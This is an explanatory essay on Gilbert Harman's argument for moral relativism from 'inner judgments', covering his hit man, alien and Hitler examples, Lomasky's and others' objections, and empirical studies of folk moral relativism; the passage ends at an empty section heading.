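# Harman's Murder, Incorporated and Hitler examples: moral relativism and inner judgments

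## Harman's distinction between inner judgments and other moral judgments

In 1975 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that it sounds odd to say that a contented hit man ought not to kill his next victim, or that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews. It does not sound odd to call the hit man a criminal or Hitler an evil man. Harman used this difference to argue for a limited form of moral relativism.

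Moral relativism is usually the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group, which is roughly how *Moral Relativism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it. Its defenders mostly argue from the depth of moral disagreement. In *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, Sosa (2005) calls Harman (1938–2021) perhaps the most significant contemporary defender of relativism. Harman also argued from disagreement in other works, but his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended", published in *The Philosophical Review*, starts from what people can and cannot comfortably say. The National Autonomous University of Mexico later published a complete translation, *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015).

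Harman's thesis is that a judgment such as "it was wrong of him to do that" makes sense only in relation to an agreement among a group of people. He compares it to calling a dog large. A dog may be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without some comparison. Harman complains that critics of relativism often attack a version that is easy to refute, which claims both that no moral principle is universal and that everyone ought to follow the principles of their own group. He agrees that this version fails, since the second claim is itself a universal moral principle.

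### Which judgments are inner

The thesis covers only what Harman calls inner judgments, which are judgments that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it is right or wrong of him to do it. "He ought not to shoot the bank manager" is an inner judgment. Calling someone evil, a traitor, an enemy or (literally) inhuman is not an inner judgment, and neither is calling an institution unjust.

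The word "wrong" can appear in both inner judgments and other moral judgments. "What he did was wrong" is not an inner judgment because it assesses an act, whereas "It was wrong of him to do it" is one because it relates a person to an act. Harman would say the first of his hit man but not the second. He treats Hitler the same way, in a passage that Manne (2011) quotes in her doctoral thesis, *Not by Reasons Alone*: "we can say without oddity that what Hitler did was wrong". Many readers will object to this because people move between the two sentences in everyday talk without noticing, but Harman's argument depends on the difference between them.

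Harman distinguishes inner judgments from other moral judgments by what the speaker supposes. We make an inner judgment about a person only if we suppose that the relevant moral considerations can motivate him. Harman describes the people in his examples as "beyond the motivational reach of the relevant moral considerations" (quoted in Lomasky, *Harman's Moral Relativism*). They do not care about these considerations, and no moral argument would make them care.

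Harman allows that speakers sometimes only pretend that someone can or cannot be moved by moral considerations. A politician may talk about an opponent as if no moral consideration could move him, so that nobody will listen to him. Parents may make inner judgments about a child who does not yet care about such considerations, hoping that the child will come to care. This allowance is sensible, but it also shields the theory from counterexamples, because when someone says that a hardened killer ought not to kill, Harman can answer that the speaker is only pretending.

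### Four senses of "ought"

A second complication is that "ought" is ambiguous, and some of its senses can properly be applied to a hit man. Harman distinguishes four senses using a sentence about the members of Murder, Incorporated, the gang that employs the hit man in his example.

| Sense of "ought" | "They ought not to go around killing people" means | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | We would not expect them to do it | "He ought to be here soon", from detectives waiting at the bank |
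| Rationality | It is not in their interest | "He ought to use the back door", of the killer planning his job |
| Evaluative "ought to be" | It is a terrible thing that they do it | "There ought to be no murders" |
| Moral "ought to do" | They act wrongly in doing it | "You ought to keep your promise" |

Only the moral "ought to do" is used to make inner judgments. The evaluative "ought to be" is most easily confused with it because it also expresses a moral view, but it is used to assess a state of affairs without stating that anyone has a reason to act. Harman credits Thomas Nagel with the observation that we would not say a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people merely because the deaths were terrible, but we might say it if the authorities ought to have had an evacuation plan. So an "ought to be" often suggests that somebody ought to have done something. Manne replies, in effect,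 that this is only a suggestion, since a speaker can cancel it by adding that nobody could have done anything.

Manne finds evidence for the ambiguity of "ought" that doesn't depend on the hit man example, in a sentence the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus considered in 1966: "Parking on highways ought to be forbidden". The prohibition would be an instruction to drivers, but "ought" is used here to say that things would be better with the prohibition in force, not to instruct anyone. "You shouldn't have to, but you do" is even harder to understand if there is only one kind of "ought". Manne adds that we evaluate people as well as situations, and that a person's wickedness includes attitudes and habits of mind as well as bad acts. Harman's position is well supported up to this point. The dispute is over whether the moral "ought to do" really fails to apply to a man who does not care.

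### From reasons to an agreement

Harman explains the misfire by what an inner judgment implies. His argument runs as follows.

1. If a speaker says that an agent morally ought to do something, the speaker implies that the agent has reasons to do it. The speaker endorses those reasons and takes it that the audience does too.
2. A person's reasons to act arise from his goals, desires or intentions.
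3. So the speaker assumes that speaker, agent and audience share certain motivating attitudes.
4. By hypothesis, these attitudes are intentions to keep an agreement.
5. So the inner judgment is relative to that agreement.

The hit man illustrates step 1. He has no reasons of the required kind, so an "ought" judgment about him implies something untrue. Harman contrasts this with calling someone evil, which he thinks implies that the considerations the speaker cares about were *not* reasons for that person. This seems too strong, since people also call a man evil when he felt some motivation to act decently and ignored it. But Harman's argument doesn't need this claim.

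Harman admits that step 2 is an assumption. He sides with Aristotle and Hume against Kant, who held that reason alone can motivate, and he leaves the full discussion for another occasion. He also says that people who accept the assumption will find that they draw his distinction between inner and other judgments. That may well be true, but it suggests that a Kantian might hear nothing odd in the same sentences.

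The agreement in step 4 is an agreement in intentions, in which each member of a group intends to act in a certain way on the understanding that the others intend the same. It involves no promise, ceremony or date of joining, and a person remains party to it for as long as he has the intention. Harman counts settled habits as intentions for this purpose. To intend something is already to be motivated to do it, so an agreement of this sort can supply the reasons that step 2 requires.

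Harman presents step 4 as a hypothesis that he cannot prove, and he defends it on the ground that it explains features of common morality. Steps 1 to 3 do not depend on it. Someone could accept them and say that the shared attitudes are sympathy and benevolence, an option Harman mentions. If every possible agent had those attitudes, inner judgments would still be relative in form, but the relativity would make no difference to what anyone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the conclusion is relativist only because Harman supposes that the motivating reasons are not universal.

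### The four-place formula

Harman treats the moral "ought" as a four-place relation, Ought(A, D, C, M), between an agent A, a type of act D, relevant considerations C, and motivating attitudes M. It means roughly that, given C and given that A has attitudes M, D is the course of action that the best reasons support for A. Speakers seldom mention C or M. Normally C is "all things considered" and M is the attitudes that the speaker and the audience share.

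Brogaard (2008), in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, gives the example "Jane ought to return the book she borrowed." Jane is A, and returning the book is D. C includes the fact that she promised to return it. M might be the intention to keep one's promises, which the speaker shares with the audience and attributes to Jane. The sentence then means that, given Jane's promise and this intention, the best reasons favour her returning the book.

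Changing C can change what someone ought to do. In one of Harman's examples, a man ought to go to a board meeting, considering that he promised to attend, but he ought to go to a funeral, considering that he is the dead person's only living relative. Every moral theory has to allow for this kind of relativity, and Harman uses it as a model for the more contentious relativity to M.

Jane might have no such attitude. In 1975 Harman called inner judgments about people who lack it "a misuse of language", in a passage that Lomasky reproduces, and Harman (1978) repeats the charge in *What Is Moral Relativism?*. Manne, however, reads him as holding that such judgments are false. The formula fits both readings, since "given that A has attitudes M" could be part of what the sentence asserts or something it takes for granted. If "he ought not to kill" is false, Harman has to accept that it is not the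 case that the hit man ought not to kill. He can decline to assert either the sentence or its denial if the sentence is a misuse of language.

Relativity to M is hard to notice unless speaker and agent differ in the attitudes in question, which they normally share. In one of Harman's examples, a man says, "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek," then announces that he himself proposes to strike back. In a case from the 1975 paper, a spy who has been unmasked by a friend might say that the friend, as a citizen, ought to turn him in, but that he hopes the friend will not. Each speaker invokes a morality he does not share. On Harman's account, these sentences still imply that the agent has reasons, but they are not inner judgments, even though they fit the formula, because the speaker does not endorse those reasons.

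A sceptic could say that the Christian sentence only reports what a code requires, as a lawyer might, and implies nothing about anyone's motives. Harman has something like an answer, though it rests on a subtle point of usage that may not support much. He thinks that when the law obliges a person to do something he has no reason at all to do, we speak of a legal obligation but would not say that legally he "ought" to do it.

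Brogaard has a more damaging objection. If Harman is right, "wrong" should work like "tall", but people use the two words differently. Someone who changes his mind about female infibulation will say that he was mistaken before, but someone who calls Michael Jordan tall for a man and later not tall for a basketball player will not. The theory also seems to turn some real disputes into misunderstandings, since two people with different moral codes would mean different things by "wrong".

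Harman replied to an earlier version of this worry. He said that two relativists who argue over whether something is wrong presuppose that they are speaking of the same morality, and that if they discover they are not, they will have to stop talking in that way. He also restricted his claim about meaning to the way relativists use moral words. This restriction weakens Brogaard's objection, but it fits poorly with the 1975 paper, which appealed to what "we" would and would not say about the hit man and did not suggest that "we" meant only relativists.

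### What the thesis leaves open

Harman describes his relativism as "a soberly logical thesis" (quoted by Lomasky), meaning a thesis about the logical form of certain judgments. It does not apply to the judgment that someone is evil or that an institution is unjust. Harman says these judgments may also be relative to an agreement, but he does not argue that they are. He neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others. A reader could therefore accept his whole argument and still believe that the morality of Murder, Incorporated is objectively worse than that of its victims.

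The thesis is also unusual in whose standards it applies. Agent relativism applies the standards of the person being judged, while appraiser relativism, the more common view, applies those of the person judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Harman's inner judgments need both, because speaker and agent must be parties to the same agreement. Two relativists with different moralities will therefore rarely be in a position to make conflicting inner judgments about the same agent. Harman's exception is an agent who accepts two moralities at once, like Sophocles' Antigone, who must either leave her brother unburied or defy the king.

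The group can be as small as one person. Some pacifists think it would be wrong of them to take part in killing but won't say it is wrong of others, though they readily say it is a bad thing that others do it. Harman counts this as further support, since these pacifists seem to draw his distinction without having heard of it.

### Moral rationalism and internalism about reasons

The first step of the argument corresponds to moral rationalism, the view that if a person morally ought to do something, he has a reason to do it. The second corresponds to internalism about reasons, the view that a person has a reason to act only if that reason connects with his existing motivations, directly or through sound deliberation. Externalism about reasons is the opposing view that a person can have a reason that connects with none of his motivations.

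Because internalism includes the words "through sound deliberation", it allows a person to have a reason he does not feel. By 1978 Harman held that a person has a conclusive reason to do something if there is warranted reasoning that would lead him to decide to do it, assuming he knew the relevant facts and was clever and rational enough. A hit man who would give up killing once he had thought it through therefore has a reason to give it up now. Harman's examples need a man who would not change his mind however much he deliberated.

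*Reasons for Action* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against confusing internalism about reasons with another thesis called internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that he has a reason to act is motivated to some degree to do so. On a related thesis, the same is true of moral judgments. If a detective says that the hit man ought not to kill, the thesis about moral judgments concerns the detective's motives, whereas internalism about reasons, which Harman relies on, concerns the hit man's.

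The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows why philosophers care so much about it. Suppose that every reason depends on a desire the agent actually has, and that an act is wrong for someone only if he has a reason not to do it (moral rationalism). Then moral absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong for every agent whatever he wants, is false. Philippa Foot avoided this conclusion by giving up moral rationalism, and many others reject the claim about desires. The entry lists Harman among those who give up absolutism. He gives up less of it than this suggests, since he can still say that what Hitler did was wrong and refuses only to say that it was wrong of Hitler to do it.

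## The Murder, Incorporated hit man and the beings from space

Harman's hit man grew up in the "family", which taught him to honour and respect its members and to feel nothing but contempt for everyone else. His assignment is to kill Bernard J. Ortcutt, a bank manager. He has no qualms because Ortcutt does not belong to the family. Harman supposes that if we tried to talk the hit man out of it, our argument would only amuse him. We could give him a reason to stop only by pointing to practical difficulties, such as the likelihood of getting caught.

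Harman concludes that we misuse language if we make an inner judgment about this man, for example by saying that he ought to spare Ortcutt. Such a judgment implies, in the wording Lomasky reproduces, that our moral considerations "carry some weight with him", but they carry none. We can still call him a criminal, a man for the police to hunt down, or an enemy of peace-loving citizens.

Harman imagines intelligent beings from space who land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. They have no reason to avoid an act just because it would injure one of us. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought to avoid injuring us anyway. We would resist them and judge them harshly, but as terrible enemies to repel or even destroy. He also describes a band of cannibals who capture and eat the sole survivor of a shipwreck. He says we might call them savages but would not say that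 they ought not to have eaten their captive.

The cannibals are the least convincing of the three examples, since Harman says little about what they care about and many people would say about them what he thinks we would not. He stipulates that the beings from space have no reason to spare us. The hit man is harder to classify because he is human, has a morality of a sort, and understands ours well enough to laugh at it. Loren Lomasky centered his 1979 objections on the hit man.

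### A car, a brain-damaged man and a gangster

Lomasky agrees that remonstrating with the hit man is somehow dubious, but he denies that the fault lies in the judgment itself. He begins with a judgment that is faulty. Suppose a friend, Jones, runs over a pedestrian in his station wagon, and Lomasky exclaims that Jones ought not to have done it. If Jones has an excuse, perhaps that the brakes failed without warning, the exclamation is hasty and false, but it still makes sense. It would make no sense to tell the station wagon that it ought not to have hit the pedestrian, because a car cannot understand or respond to moral reasons.

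His other example is a man in a park who strokes the hair of Lomasky's young son and frightens the boy. Lomasky starts to berate the man, who stares blankly, and then learns from a bystander that because of brain damage the man didn't realize he might scare a child. Lomasky would now stop saying that the man acted wrongly, but he could still say that the man is a menace to small children and needs a keeper. Lomasky admits that this looks much like Harman's treatment of the hit man.

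But the hit man, unlike the brain-damaged man, who can respond to no inner judgments, can respond to many. He has some conception of the good, recognises that we are making moral claims on him and understands why we protest, but he rejects what we say. On Lomasky's view, then, it makes sense to make an inner judgment about anyone who can grasp such judgments and act on them, even if the considerations behind that particular judgment do not move him.

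That is a plausible alternative to Harman's condition, but the two examples don't favour it, because the car and the brain-damaged man fail both Harman's condition and Lomasky's. Also, the man in the park did not know that he might frighten a child, and such ignorance excuses people with healthy brains too. Perhaps Lomasky withdraws his judgment because the man has an excuse, as Jones might have had, in which case the judgment was false rather than senseless.

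### "You ought to kill Ortcutt"

Lomasky has a better argument for separating the hit man from the brain-damaged man. Suppose someone tells the hit man, "We all have our jobs to do; yours is to kill Ortcutt," and adds that he ought to do it. The hit man would understand this and doubtless agree. It might even motivate him if, as Lomasky imagines, inflation had cut into his pay and his enthusiasm was flagging. So the judgment is appropriate by Harman's own standard. Lomasky argues that if "you ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense, its denial should make sense too.

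Strictly speaking, the denial of "you ought to kill Ortcutt" is "it is not the case that you ought to kill Ortcutt", which leaves the hit man free to do as he likes. Harman could accept this denial without accepting the stronger claim "you ought not to kill Ortcutt". This is a small point, since it would still be strange if we could tell a man that he ought to kill someone but could not tell him that he ought not to.

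Harman's four-place formula gives a fuller answer. Every moral "ought" is relative to some motivating attitudes. "You ought to kill Ortcutt" is relative to the hit man's loyalty to the family, while "You ought not to kill Ortcutt" is relative to a concern for human life that the speaker and the audience share and the hit man lacks. The two sentences therefore conflict no more than "large for a chihuahua" conflicts with "not large for a dog". The real opposite of the encouragement would be "As a member of the family, you ought not to kill Ortcutt", which makes sense but is false. It might well be true if Ortcutt belonged to the family.

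Harman would also deny that the encouragement is an inner judgment when it comes from an outsider. He would describe it as a use of "ought" in inverted commas, like "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek".

Lomasky foresaw this kind of reply, which holds that the speaker has in effect made an agreement with the gangster by approving of the killing. He thinks it begs the question, because Harman is at this stage using our sense of what sounds odd as evidence for relativism, and so cannot also use relativism to explain away a sentence that sounds fine. Lomasky adds that the encouragement could move the hit man even if he did not think the speaker shared his reasons.

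The charge is not decisive, because Harman's answer needs only the claim that "ought" can shift from one set of attitudes to another, not the whole theory of agreements. The Christian example supports that claim without the hit man example. Lomasky, too, relies on an assumption, that "ought" has no such hidden relativity. Without it, the two sentences about Ortcutt are not opposites, so the pair is not neutral evidence for either Harman or Lomasky. Another possibility is that the encouragement uses the "ought" of rationality, as in "he ought to use the back door", and is not a moral judgment.

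### Whether the remark is faulty or only pointless

Lomasky's third argument concerns what we say about the hit man to other people. Telling a bystander that the brain-damaged man ought not to have done what he did is as senseless as telling the man himself. But "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" seems to make good sense when said about the hit man. Lomasky imagines saying it to an ardent Kantian who is distraught at the thought of murder, but who also believes that people should keep their promises and knows that the killer has agreed to a contract. The remark would have a point, because the Kantian respects the speaker's moral insight and often acts on it. Since "You ought not to kill Ortcutt" is about the same man, Lomasky infers that it must be meaningful too.

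Lomasky is surely right that the sentence is meaningful, but Harman may not have to deny this. Harman's complaint is that the sentence implies something untrue about the hit man's reasons, and a sentence can do that and still be meaningful. "He has stopped beating his dog" is meaningful even when said of a man who never had a dog. Lomasky's choice of a Kantian listener also helps Harman, because a Kantian believes that reason alone gives everyone, hit men included, a reason not to murder, and so accepts the implication that Harman thinks false. Lomasky would have done better with a listener who agreed that the hit man had no reason to refrain from murder but still wanted to know whether he ought to refrain.

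Lomasky explains the oddity pragmatically. The remark sounds odd because making it would be pointless, which leaves open whether it is true. He says that morality is above all practical, and that people generally do not criticise a plan when they are convinced that criticism will not change it. He compares this to warning someone about an approaching vehicle. If the warning cannot affect what the person does, there is no point in giving it, but it is still a warning. Lomasky grants that inner judgments may *suggest* that the agent has reasons, but denies that they imply it.

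This explains quite well why it would be odd to lecture the hit man. It explains less well why it would be odd to make the judgment *about* him, which was Harman's topic. People constantly pass judgment on those who will never hear it, including the dead, and nobody finds this strange. Lomasky answers that a decent listener does not need to be told that gangland killings are wrong. But such a listener does not need to be told that the hit man is a criminal either, and that remark sounds fine to Harman. A pragmatic explanation has to show why the inner judgment in particular sounds odd, and neither futility nor obviousness does so. Many English speakers, however, will hear nothing odd in "He ought not to kill Ortcutt", so for them there is nothing to explain.

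### People who are still learning to care

In 1988 William Langenfus argued that Harman's theory cannot make sense of how we use ordinary moral judgments to teach people who are only beginning to learn moral ideas, although moral education seems to depend on this use. On Harman's theory, a person has a moral obligation only if he has some adequate motivation to observe it, whether he feels that motivation now or is merely disposed to feel it.

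One answer draws on Harman's 1975 remark about parents who pretend that a child already cares, in the hope that he will come to care. He thought the same of political speeches meant to revive a lapsed sense of morality in government. On this account, a father who tells his small son that he ought not to hit his sister may be treating the boy as the person he hopes the boy will become.

It is awkward to say that parents are pretending, because most would insist that they are telling the boy something true, and that he ought not to hit his sister even on days when he doesn't care. If they are pretending, moral education begins with a falsehood that becomes true once the child accepts it. Harman could reply that the pretence is seldom needed, because nearly every child has some sympathy for his sister and some wish to please his parents. But the more readily he attributes such motives to people,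 the harder it is to be sure that the hit man has none, since the hit man also respects and honours some people.

### The invulnerable Martians

Philosophers often test whether a sentence implies something or merely suggests it by checking whether a speaker can add a denial of it without contradiction. An example here is "He has no reason whatsoever not to kill Ortcutt, but he ought not to." If this is a contradiction, inner judgments imply reasons, as Harman holds, but if it is only surprising, Lomasky's explanation is better. Harman later tried a similar test on his students.

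Harman suggested in a seminar that a significant number of people may be moral relativists. The philosopher Stephen Stich wondered whether the number varied between cultures, but in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* he complained that he could not tell what to test for. Harman had defined relativism by the best way of "assigning truth conditions" to moral judgments, and Stich objected that his grandmother would have no clear idea what that meant. Harman replied in an undated note, *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, with a test that needs no technical terms.

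He asks students to suppose that Martians land on Earth and are invulnerable to attack. The Martians do not care about human beings at all and have no reason to refrain from harming them. He then asks whether the Martians might still be morally required to refrain, and whether it would be wrong of them to harm people. He presumably makes them invulnerable to rule out fear of retaliation, the counterpart of the hit man's risk of getting caught.

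One kind of student says no straight away. Harman thinks this strongly suggests that the student is a relativist.

Another student says that it would be wrong of the Martians to harm people and, when Harman asks, that they have a moral reason not to. Harman points out that the Martians are supposed to have no reason at all. The student then grants that they have no moral reason and, after a further question, that it would not be wrong of them to harm people. Harman is inclined to think that only a relativist could have this exchange.

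A third student also says yes and keeps that answer after hearing the same reminder. This student had taken "no reason" to mean no reason of self-interest, and does not see how the Martians could lack a moral reason to refrain from harm. Harman concludes that this student is very probably not a relativist.

Harman presents these dialogues as typical of exchanges he has had in class. He does not say how many students gave each answer.

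Harman's inferences depend on his definition, in the same note, of moral absolutism as the view that a single set of moral demands applies to everyone and that everyone has strong reasons to adhere to it. Anyone who grants that the Martians lack such reasons has given up absolutism in this sense. But a Kantian could also give the first student's answer, on the grounds that a creature with no reason to refrain would do no wrong, and still doubt that any rational creature could lack such a reason. The answer is therefore better evidence of moral rationalism than of relativism. The student who gives way is answering leading questions from his professor, and his "I guess not" may be partly politeness.

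The student who does not give way matters most. He accepts the first step of Harman's argument, that a moral "ought" brings reasons with it. But he denies that creatures could lack a moral reason to spare us just because they do not care about us. He therefore rejects internalism about reasons, which Harman assumed in 1975 and did not defend. Further evidence about how people use "ought" will not settle that disagreement.

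Two of the three students in the dialogues begin by saying that it would be wrong of the Martians to harm people, which is just the kind of sentence Harman had said would sound odd. He does not remark on this. These two notice a problem, if at all, only when he reminds them of his stipulation. He also reports no student who accepts that the Martians have no reason whatsoever but maintains that it would be wrong of them anyway. If Lomasky is right, that answer is coherent, and it would be useful to know whether anyone gave it.

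### Experiments on ordinary speakers

Researchers have also used extraterrestrials in controlled experiments with larger groups of people, but usually in a different role. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York short accounts of two acts. In one, a man named Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passerby. A classmate thinks the act is wrong, and somebody else thinks it is permissible. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

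Average agreement was 5.4 when the second judge was a fellow student and 4.4 when he came from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. It fell to 3.2 when he was a "Pentar", an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The same pattern appeared among 151 students in Singapore and among 61 students in Charleston who saw all three judges side by side. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2018.

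These results do not bear directly on Harman's claim. The Pentar only judges what a human has done, whereas Harman's beings from space act themselves. The students were deciding whether two judges who disagree could both be right, which is a question about appraiser relativism. In a further study of 118 students, Sarkissian and colleagues made the person who acts American for some students and Algerian for others, and found no overall effect. But they changed only his nationality, not what he cared about.

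It is also somewhat unclear what the answers mean. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and found the same decline, with averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. They then asked what participants had assumed about the second judge. Participants mostly assumed that a fellow American would understand that the victim did not want to be harmed (5.7 out of 7), but were much less inclined to assume this of the Pentar (3.4). Some may have excused the Pentar because they thought it had misunderstood the act.

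To check this, Sousa and colleagues told 238 people about an alien who thinks the stabbing is not wrong and varied what the alien could feel and understand.

| The alien who approves of the stabbing | Participants who said that only the human judge was correct |
|---|---|
| Feels love, friendship, pleasure and pain, and understands that people find being stabbed undesirable because it hurts | 74% |
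| Feels none of these, but understands | 70% |
| Neither feels nor understands | 48% |

Whether the alien understood made a large difference, but whether it had feelings made almost none. Lomasky similarly distinguished the brain-damaged man, who does not understand, from the gangster, who understands but does not care. The parallel is only suggestive, because a person could think the alien's opinion mistaken and still find it odd to say that the alien ought not to stab anyone.

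Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler (2013), in *The moral universalism-relativism debate*, came closer to Harman by varying the morality of the person who acts. They told 991 people, mostly from the United States and India, about two ship's officers who each give a drunken sailor five lashes. On one ship everybody considers whipping an appropriate punishment, and on the other nobody does. About 61% of participants thought it morally permissible for the first officer to whip the sailor, against 46% for the second. Most participants gave the same answer for both officers, and only 17% permitted the first whipping and condemned the second, as a relativist would.

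This is evidence about agent relativism, but the officers are not much like the hit man. They follow or break the custom of their ship, and nothing in the story suggests that moral argument couldn't move them. In a second experiment, Quintelier and colleagues made the killer himself a Pentar, from a people who value beauty and care nothing for life, which is very close to Harman's case. But they asked participants whether the act was permissible and whether other people's verdicts on it were true, and Harman never denied that we can condemn what such a creature does. To test his claim, experimenters would have to keep the Pentar but change the wording, to see whether people who readily say "What he did was wrong" hesitate to say "It was wrong of him to do it".

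## Hitler, Stalin and slave owners

Harman thinks it sounds "too weak", as Manne quotes him, to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews, or that it was wrong of him to do so. He accepts the first claim if it means only that the extermination "ought never to have happened", which is the evaluative "ought to be". He also accepts "What Hitler did was wrong".

Harman gives the same explanation here as he gave for the hit man. By acting as he did, Hitler showed that he "could not have been susceptible to the moral considerations" behind our judgment, in the wording Lomasky quotes. When he lists his assumptions, Harman more carefully says only that there might have been no reason at all for Hitler not to give the order. He is right to be cautious, because people do terrible things despite feeling scruples, so a terrible act is poor evidence that the person had none.

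Harman calls "It was wrong of Hitler" "too weak", which is a different complaint from the "misuse of language" he finds in the hit man case. An understatement can be true and use words correctly, as "Mount Everest is more than a hundred metres high" does. If "It was wrong of Hitler" is weak in that way, then it is true, and Hitler is no longer an example of someone about whom we cannot make inner judgments.

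The phrase "too weak" is also surprising on Harman's own theory. An inner judgment implies that the agent had reasons to act otherwise, which "What he did was wrong" does not. So the inner judgment about Hitler should fail because it claims too much. Perhaps Harman means that the attitude is too weak. Saying that a man ought not to have done something treats him as someone we could have argued with, which seems too mild for Hitler. But a mild tone doesn't make a judgment false. Manne, who sides with Harman here, thinks that even "too weak" understates the problem. When Harman repeated the charge of misuse in 1978, he applied it to every judgment of an agent by a morality the agent does not accept, and he did not mention weakness.

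### The comparison with Stalin

Another obvious explanation is that "wrong of him" is too weak for so enormous a crime. Harman tries to rule this out with Stalin, another mass murderer. He imagines someone who thinks well of Stalin and believes that Stalin knew his course would mean the murder of millions and dreaded it. Stalin went ahead, reluctantly and in anguish, because the alternative seemed to him an even greater disaster. Harman thinks we could easily add that Stalin ought not to have taken that course all the same, and that it was wrong of him. Since millions die in this story too, Harman concludes that the size of the crime does not cause the oddity.

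Lomasky answers in an endnote, though he does not discuss Stalin. He returns to his friend Jones, who has run over a pedestrian, and imagines calmly remarking that obliterating pedestrians is wrong, in general and in this case, instead of crying out. Lomasky says the remark would be ludicrous even though it condemns Jones's conduct as much as the cry does, so the fault must lie in its tone. Similarly, he argues, the enormity of what Hitler did is enough to make the inner judgment sound misplaced, whatever we believe about whether moral considerations could move Hitler.

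The Stalin comparison is inconclusive because it keeps the scale of the killing but changes the motive. Harman needs some change of this kind, since he wants a killer whom moral considerations could motivate. But a man who kills to prevent something worse has a possible justification, so "It was wrong of him all the same" answers a real question about him, whereas nobody needs to be told that Hitler did wrong. Lomasky could add that enormity depends on more than numbers, and that a reluctant killer is less barbarous than an eager one.

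Two other cases distinguish the explanations better. In the first, a camp commandant believes that murder is wrong and is sickened by his first weeks in the job, but carries on because he wants a promotion. Moral considerations do reach him, so Harman should find nothing odd in "It was wrong of him to run the camp", but to many people it will sound far too weak.

Harman's hit man might, on his day off, get too much change from a blind newsagent and keep it without guilt because the newsagent is not family. If Harman is right, "It was wrong of him to keep the money" should sound odd, and the offence is far too small for enormity to explain any oddness.

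| Case | "It was wrong of him", if being out of moral reach causes the oddity | "It was wrong of him", if enormity causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler | Odd | Odd |
| Stalin, as his admirer sees him | Not odd | Odd, unless his motive makes the crime less monstrous |
| The ambitious commandant | Not odd | Odd |
| The hit man and the change | Odd | Not odd |

The sentence about the change sounds fairly normal. Harman could reply that listeners forget his stipulation, since most people who keep a blind man's money feel at least a little guilty and it takes effort to imagine someone who feels nothing. That is possible, but then listeners may forget the stipulation about murder too. Lomasky claims only that enormity is *enough* to make an inner judgment sound misplaced, so he could allow that other things sometimes have the same effect.

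Harman has better evidence than the Stalin example, though he does not use it for this purpose. "What Hitler did was wrong" and "It was wrong of Hitler to do it" both apply the word "wrong" to the same crime. If the crime were too big for that word, both sentences should sound feeble, but Harman hears a problem only in the second. Lomasky would probably hear it in both, because his calm remark about pedestrians condemns a kind of act and is not an inner judgment. For readers who agree with Lomasky, there is no contrast for Harman to explain.

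*A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* treats Hitler as a man who could not be made to feel remorse and Stalin as one who could. It argues that if moral reasons depend on such facts, then Stalin acted wrongly and Hitler did not. The most that seems to follow is that nobody can rightly be blamed for doing what he had no psychological reason to avoid. This would be an objective moral fact, so it hardly helps an appraiser relativist.

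Harman can resist some of this. He says that what Hitler did was wrong and that Hitler was evil, and it is hard to see how calling a man evil differs from blaming him. But his view still has the uncomfortable result that the anguished killer is open to a criticism that doesn't apply to the untroubled one.

Nicholas Sturgeon claims that Hitler would not have ordered the extermination if he had not been morally depraved, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on Sturgeon's *Moral explanations* (1985). This claim belongs to a different dispute with Harman, about whether moral facts explain what people do.

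### Two slave-owning societies

Slave owners are a less extreme case than Hitler, since they may share much of our morality. Harman imagines two societies in which everybody, including the slaves, accepts a long tradition of hereditary slavery.

In the first society, other parts of the shared morality, together with the facts, already imply that nobody should own slaves and that slaves have no obligation to put up with their condition. People overlook this, perhaps because they believe a myth that slaves are physically and mentally subhuman. If someone exposed the myth, the incoherence in the society's morality would be obvious. Harman says the owners ought to free their slaves even by the standards of the old agreement. This fits his later view that a person can have reasons he would recognise only if he knew the facts and reasoned well.

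Nothing in the second society's morality counts against slavery. Its members could know all the facts and find no incoherence. They might still acquire reasons to abolish slavery, such as a threat from hostile neighbours or rebellious slaves, but their existing morality would not give them any.

We can say that the first owners ought not to have owned slaves, because we can appeal to principles they share with us. Harman allows only non-inner judgments about the second owners. We can say that their society is unjust and that slavery there is a bad thing and ought not to exist, but we cannot properly say that it was wrong of them to own slaves.

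Harman says that inner judgments become less appropriate the more remote a society is from ours, and the harder it is to see our morality as a later stage of theirs. Treating this as a matter of degree is sensible, since real societies rarely share all of our principles or none of them. It also makes the theory harder to test, because someone who readily condemns Roman slave owners may see more continuity with Rome than Harman does.

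Later in the paper Harman doubts that the second society could exist in quite the form he described, because treating people differently according to whether they were born slave or free is arbitrary. He thinks that people reasoning about what to do try to make their attitudes coherent, partly by getting rid of arbitrary distinctions, but also try to change as little as possible and to satisfy their desires. For slave owners, these last two aims could outweigh coherence, so that on balance they have no reason to change. Harman thinks the same tendency towards coherence explains why we object, weakly and inconsistently, to cruelty to animals, even though nobody has made an agreement with them. Slaves, unlike animals, can organise and threaten to rebel, which gives their owners a selfish reason to accept a broader morality.

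On Harman's account, a slave who no longer intends to keep the agreement has left it, so the others can no longer say that he ought to obey. They can treat him as an outlaw or an enemy, within any limits their own agreement sets. He also cannot say that it is wrong of them to keep him as a slave, unless their morality gives him some basis for saying so. Many readers will think that he, more than anyone, is entitled to say it.

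### From shared attitudes to an agreement

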